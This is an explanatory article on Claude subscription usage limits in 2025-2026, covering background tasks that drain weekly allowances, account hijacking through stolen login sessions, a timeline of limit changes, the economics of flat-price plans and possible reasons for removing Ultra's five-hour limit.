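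A task left running in the background can also use up the week's allowance overnight. Claude can run scheduled tasks, and an agent may keep retrying a step that fails every time. The old five-hour limit would have paused such a task after it used about a quarter of the week's allowance. On a verified Ultra account, it can use all the allowance that is left, and then usage credits if they are turned on.

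The usual sign is a weekly bar that is higher in the morning than it was the evening before. A simple test can help to find the cause:

1. Close every Claude Code session, pause scheduled and cloud tasks, and disconnect outside tools.
2. Write down the weekly percentage and don't use Claude for an hour.
3. Check the percentage again. If it hasn't changed, restart the tasks one at a time and watch which one moves it.

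If the bar keeps rising with everything off, someone else may be using the account.

### Stolen logins

That happened to Grant De Swardt, an independent AI consultant in East Sussex, England, who had Max 20x. On 4 August 2026 he noticed his usage rising although he wasn't working. The next day he disconnected his tools and paused scheduled and cloud tasks, but his usage still rose from 45% to 55%. On Max 20x, those ten percentage points were as much as a Pro subscriber gets in a week. The details come from 凤凰网's *Claude额度离奇消失，Anthropic确认账号被黑客盗用* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

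Anthropic told De Swardt that someone had used a compromised session key (the data that keeps a user signed in) to create unauthorised logins for Claude Code. A suspicious third-party service appeared to be running other people's tasks on his account. Anthropic could not determine how the service got access.

The company suspended De Swardt's paid account, ended all its sessions and refunded £44.49, or about $60 according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage*. The refund covered the unused part of his subscription, roughly nine days of a $200 month. He got the account back after about two weeks, but cancelled and moved to a competing tool.

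Other users described similar problems. One said usage jumped from 0 to 49% in 12 minutes after a few prompts and a web search. Another reported an upgrade and a card charge they hadn't approved, while usage went from 0 to 100%. These are users' own accounts, and a jump during active use could also have an ordinary cause, such as a very long conversation.

Anthropic did confirm a wider problem. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, reported on 31 August that the company had begun signing out affected users. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords and login data from a computer. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* reported that Anthropic traced the thefts to six infostealer families, on both Windows and macOS, and said its own systems had not been breached.

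In its email to customers, Anthropic said one warning sign is that limits seem to refill and then run down while the subscriber isn't using Claude. The company removed saved payment cards from affected accounts and refunded the extra charges it could link to the thefts.

A strong password gives little protection here. Security Affairs' *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* explains that the thief copies a session that is already signed in, and so avoids both the password and any second login step. According to the security company Malwarebytes, the thief can also spend usage credits, and auto-reload may then buy more. This is a good reason to keep auto-reload off and the spending limit low.

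De Swardt never received the warning email and found no evidence of malware on his computer. Infostealers may therefore not explain his case, though the effect on his allowance was the same.

### What to do about unexplained use

Signing out stops the current thief, but malware that is still on the computer can steal the next session as well. Anthropic's advice, as given in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*, and the notice from ThaiCERT suggest this order:

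1. Scan the computer for malware and remove what the scan finds.
2. From a different, clean device, change the password of the email account linked to Claude and renew its two-step login.
3. End all open Google and browser sessions.
4. Sign in to Claude again, and add a payment card only once the computer is clean.

The subscriber should also turn off usage credits straight away and report the problem to Anthropic's support team.

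Proving that someone else has used your account may be difficult. De Swardt asked for detailed records of his usage, but Anthropic didn't provide an itemised list. TechCrunch found that Anthropic's support system shows only total use, so a thief who takes a little each day could go unnoticed for months. Anthropic declined to comment when TechCrunch asked how customers could tell whether someone was misusing their account.

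This is a serious gap in a $200 plan that Anthropic sells for work people leave running unattended. A list showing each session's time, device and share of the allowance would let subscribers tell a forgotten task from theft. Until Anthropic provides one, they can write down the weekly percentage when they stop work and again when they start. Dated screenshots taken while every task is paused would also give the support team something to check.

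## Why Anthropic lifted one limit and kept the other

Anthropic introduced the weekly limit in August 2025 and began removing Ultra's five-hour limit in October 2026. It changed its terms repeatedly between those dates, and how often it did so is the best guide to how long the current terms may last.

### The changes since July 2025

| Date | Change | Effect on subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025 | Anthropic announces weekly limits, with a separate one for Opus 4 | Tighter from 28 August |
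| March 2026 | Five-hour allowances run down faster at busy weekday hours | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Anthropic stops plans from covering some outside agent tools | Tighter |
| 6 May 2026 | Claude Code's five-hour allowances double, and the busy-hours rule ends there | Looser |
| 13 May 2026 | Claude Code's weekly limits rise by 50% | Looser until 31 August |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic pauses a plan to meter automated use separately | None |
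| 19 July 2026 | Pro loses its included Fable use | Tighter on Pro |
| 14 September 2026 | Claude Code's standard weekly limits rise by 25% | Looser |
| 7 October 2026 | Max and Ultra gain monthly API credits | Looser |
| 30 October 2026 | Anthropic begins removing Ultra's five-hour limit | Looser on Ultra |

Anthropic announced the weekly limits in response to round-the-clock use and account sharing, and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of users. In the same email, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it wrote that it was "committed to supporting long-running use cases through other options in the future". It therefore knew that its limits interfered with long tasks more than a year before it gave that as its reason for removing Ultra's five-hour limit.

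According to the software developer Schmalbach, Anthropic stopped Pro and Max subscribers from using their plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw in April 2026 because the tools strained its computing and engineering resources. The ban either ended soon afterwards or didn't cover every tool, since by 15 June Anthropic was telling subscribers that use through third-party apps still counted toward their plan limits.

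In that notice, Anthropic also paused a larger change. It had planned to take automated use, such as scripts and agent toolkits, out of the ordinary plan limits and charge for it at API prices against a separate monthly credit. The API credits it introduced in October work differently because automated use can still draw on the plan as well.

Anthropic linked the May increases to new computing capacity, including capacity from a deal with SpaceX. It also raised limits for API customers on the same day. 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users* reported that customers on the lowest API tier could send 16 times as much text per minute as before and receive ten times as much. Anthropic would probably not have raised these limits so much if it were still short of computing capacity.

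The 50% increase in weekly limits was originally due to end on 13 July, according to Verdent's *claude code limits doubled may 2026* (2026). Verdent estimated that the increase raised weekly Opus use from about 50 hours to 75 on Max 5x, and from about 200 to 300 on Max 20x. These figures give Max 20x four times the weekly use of Max 5x, but only its five-hour allowance was four times as large.

Anthropic later extended the offer to 31 August and said weekly limits would then return to their standard levels. The permanent 25% increase followed two weeks later. The next table shows the combined effect on Claude Code, with April 2026 allowances set to 100. It assumes that the 25% applied to the standard limit and that the summer offer ended on time. The last column starts from Dobrushskiy's measurement on Max 20x.

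| Period in 2026 | Five-hour allowance | Weekly allowance | Share of the week in one full five-hour allowance, Max 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 100 | 100 | 15% |
| 6 to 12 May | 200 | 100 | 30% |
| 13 May to 31 August | 200 | 150 | 20% |
| 1 to 13 September | 200 | 100 | 30% |
| 14 September to 29 October | 200 | 125 | 24% |

A programmer who subscribed in June therefore has a sixth less weekly use now than in her first months, even though the standard limit has gone up.

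The last column also helps explain why the five-hour limit was easier to give up. In April, a Max 20x subscriber reached it after using 15% of the week's allowance, but by October the figure was 24%. The limit was doing less to spread out demand, so Anthropic lost less by removing it.

Unscheduled refills, like OpenAI's in July 2026, make one week more generous without changing the terms.

### What a flat price has to cover

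Subscribers who pay the same price can cost a provider very different amounts. In an invented example, 100 people each pay $200 a month, which brings in $20,000.

| Subscribers | Number | Computing cost each | Total cost | Total if a weekly limit holds each person to $500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 75 | $40 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Regular users | 20 | $200 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Round-the-clock users | 5 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
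| All | 100 | | $22,000 | $9,500 |

Without a weekly limit, five people account for more than two thirds of the cost, and the provider loses $2,000 a month. It could break even by raising the price to $220, but light users already pay far more than they cost. If 25 of them left, the remaining 75 subscribers would have to pay $280 each. That increase would drive out more light users, eventually leaving the plan with mainly the most expensive customers.

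A weekly limit prevents this without affecting the other 95 people, so a provider can remove almost any other restriction on a flat-price plan more safely than it can remove the cap on total use.

The case for a cap on bursts depends on how many computers the provider has. Suppose all subscribers together need 16,800 hours of computer time a week. If they spread it evenly over the week's 168 hours, the provider needs 100 computers. If they use it all in the same 40 working hours, the provider needs 420, most of which sit idle at night.

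A five-hour limit pushes some of that work out of the busy hours, but it also stops people who work at 3 a.m., when computers are free. The March rule was more precise, since it applied only at busy times. Commenters on the July 2025 email suggested letting subscribers schedule jobs for quiet hours. Anthropic's half-price batches for API customers already work in a similar way.

Long background jobs suit quiet hours. When an engineer in California leaves Claude working overnight, it uses computers that American office workers don't need then, although Europe's working day has begun by early morning in California.

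Removing the five-hour limit costs Anthropic something, even with the weekly limit unchanged. Many subscribers don't use their whole weekly allowance, and some fell short because the five-hour limit kept making them wait. If a subscriber used 60% of the allowance before the change and uses 75% now, serving that person costs a quarter more. But the most an account can cost is still a full weekly allowance, as it was before.

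### What the securities filings show

Four days before the renaming, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in the United States by filing the required *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Businesses that pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 80%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* by the journalist Kahn (2026), who is not the Kahn suing Anthropic. All other revenue, including from all the individual plans, was about $3.2 billion. Ultra accounts for only part of that, so a change to its limits matters much less to Anthropic's finances than the price of API use does.

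Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the same six months on computing to serve its customers, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models. Subscribers therefore compete for computing capacity with Anthropic's researchers as well as its business customers, and their share depends partly on how the company divides it.

The filings also show Anthropic's commitments to future computing capacity, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put at roughly $800 billion and expected to grow. Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its customers use Claude, so letting a subscriber use a computer it already has to pay for at a quiet hour adds little to the bill.

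Capacity was expensive in the months before the change. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributed the loss to short-term computing contracts. Revenue still rose to $17 billion, though growth had slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

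These figures don't show what a single heavy subscriber costs. The evidence on that is an anecdote from July 2025. A commenter on the weekly-limits email, who had a $200 plan, described using Claude Code with Opus for about five hours a day, four days a week. A tracking tool valued this usage at about $120 a day at API prices, and about $1,800 for the month so far. The commenter concluded that Anthropic must be losing money on the plan.

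The true cost was lower than $1,800, because API prices include Anthropic's profit margin. According to the 2026 filings, serving customers cost about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue ($2.4 billion ÷ $16.28 billion), which would put the cost of the commenter's use at roughly $265. Anthropic also says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, which would put the cost below $900.

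Both estimates are above $200, so the commenter may well have been right about the loss, though it was probably much smaller than a calculation based on API prices would indicate. The estimates apply company-wide averages from 2026 to one anonymous person's use a year earlier, so they don't show what the average subscriber costs.

### Possible reasons for the October change

Anthropic has given one reason for removing the five-hour limit and another for the new names. Other explanations are based on timing or the plans' prices.

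| Explanation | Basis | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer background tasks | Anthropic's email to subscribers | Removing the five-hour limit |
| Confusion over "20x" | Overell's post | The new name |
| More computing capacity | Anthropic's reason for the May increases | Removing the five-hour limit |
| Competition with OpenAI | Timing, and the view of some reporters | Removing the five-hour limit, and the date |
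| The class action | Timing, and the same dispute over "20x" | The new name |
| The coming share sale | Timing | The date |
| A stronger reason to choose Ultra over Max | The two plans' prices | Removing the limit only on Ultra |

**Background tasks.** Changes in Anthropic's products support its explanation, because long unattended jobs were no longer only for programmers. In January 2026 the company released Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work across several programs, and in September it began merging Cowork with the main Claude app. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that people took up Cowork faster than they had taken up Claude Code at the same stage.

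But Max subscribers can give Claude the same jobs, and they still have a five-hour limit. The explanation shows why the limit had become a nuisance, but not why Anthropic lifted it only on the $200 plan.

Anthropic may have removed Ultra's five-hour limit to give buyers another reason to pay for the plan, since they can now see that it gives no discount on weekly use compared with Max. Anthropic hasn't said that this was its aim, but it would be an ordinary commercial decision. Removing the limit only on Ultra also keeps the number of accounts without it fairly small.

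Anthropic probably could not have removed the five-hour limit, which capped bursts of use, if its computers were still overloaded at busy times, as they seem to have been in March. The short-term contracts of the third quarter probably helped. Newer models may have helped too. Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, but part of that saving is a lower price per token, so the computing needed for each task probably fell by less than 40%.

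More capacity allowed Anthropic to remove Ultra's five-hour limit, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose that change. The company could have used the same computers to raise everyone's weekly limit, as it did in May.

One likely reason for the change was competition with OpenAI, which had raised the allowances on its larger plans on 29 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. 智东西 described Anthropic's change as the latest move in a contest to win and keep users. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and that users had disliked several of its Opus models.

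One day is too short to plan new names, a verification system and a gradual removal of the limit, so Anthropic must have prepared most of this earlier. OpenAI's announcement could at most have affected the date. The two offers were also different, since OpenAI's gave many subscribers more total use and Anthropic's did not.

The class action and Overell's apology concern the same misunderstanding, so they are hard to separate as reasons for the new name. Anthropic had known about the lawsuit for more than four months by the time of the renaming, and dropping "20x" limits any future claims. However, removing the five-hour limit would have required a new name anyway. Lifting that limit does not address the plaintiffs' complaint, which is about weekly use.

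智东西 reported that Anthropic hoped to list its shares in the week of 16 November. Anthropic would welcome happier subscribers before the listing, but investors also care about costs. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* had predicted that subsidised AI use "won't survive investor scrutiny", which would lead to tighter limits or higher prices. Keeping the weekly limit fits that prediction better than removing the five-hour limit does, but no direct evidence connects the listing with either decision.

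The most likely explanation is that Anthropic removed the five-hour limit to support long tasks, since by October it had enough capacity to allow them on its most expensive plan, and kept the weekly limit because a flat price requires one. Rivalry with OpenAI is the most plausible undocumented influence, though it would have mainly affected the timing.

### How people reacted

Tibo, who leads Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, replied to Anthropic's post with a joke. In 智东西's Chinese version, he suggested Anthropic announce a 28-day reset period. 梦瑶 paraphrased it as advice to learn from a "28-day reset plan" and took it as a sign that OpenAI was unimpressed. The reply shows how closely the companies watch each other, but it isn't evidence of why Anthropic acted.

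Another joke on X, which 梦瑶 thought had a point, was that "Fable 5.5" would use up the five-hour limit so quickly that the only solution was to buy the $200 plan. 梦瑶 otherwise welcomed the end of an annoying restriction, but called the timing awkward because OpenAI had increased its allowances a day earlier.

Subscribers had reacted much more strongly to the weekly limits in 2025. One wrote that a weekly limit made them nervous even though they didn't expect to reach it, because running out could leave them without Claude for days. That subscriber would have preferred a limit that reset about every 36 hours. Others complained that they couldn't see how much they had used, so they held back and left much of their allowance unused.

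Tessl's *why claude code is capping power users and what it means* reported similar requests for clearer and more predictable limits. It also quoted a subscriber who noticed that the $200 plan's Opus allowance was less than double that of the $100 plan.

The usage page now has progress bars, which resolve the complaint about hidden use. The worry about long waits still applies, because Anthropic removed only the five-hour limit and kept the one that can make people wait several days.

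### How long the terms may last

Anthropic reserves the right to change usage limits. It told subscribers in July 2025 that it might adjust them as it learned how developers used Claude Code, and its share-sale filing lists changing limits as a business risk.

Anthropic has changed its usage limits often. Between March and October 2026, no combination of five-hour and weekly limits in Claude Code lasted longer than about 16 weeks. People who only chat with Claude saw fewer changes, because most of the increases applied only to Claude Code.

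The weekly limit looks like the more stable of the two. Since it took effect, none of the changes in the record has lowered its standard level, and the one clear fall came at the end of a temporary offer. Anthropic is also unlikely to remove it. Google once advertised "No weekly rate limit" for its Ultra plan in Antigravity. After subscribers found that Claude models there took days to refresh, Google changed the wording to "Highest weekly rate limits", according to users in *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*

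Ultra's lack of a five-hour limit is less secure. If too many verified accounts run heavy jobs at busy times, Anthropic could bring back a rule like the one from March. It introduced that rule when demand was high and dropped it for Claude Code within ten weeks, once it had more computers. Another shortage of computers would be the clearest sign that Anthropic might tighten Ultra's terms.

Anthropic could go further and abandon subscriptions, charging everyone by use, as an analyst named Rolfes expected in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Most of its revenue already comes from usage charges, but the recent changes to the individual plans suggest otherwise. Anthropic paused its plan to meter automated use, added API credits and made its most expensive subscription more attractive.

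Max and Ultra subscribers risk little if the terms get worse, because they pay monthly and can leave at the next renewal. Annual Pro subscribers have less protection. Those who subscribed before July 2026 lost their included Fable use partway through the year.
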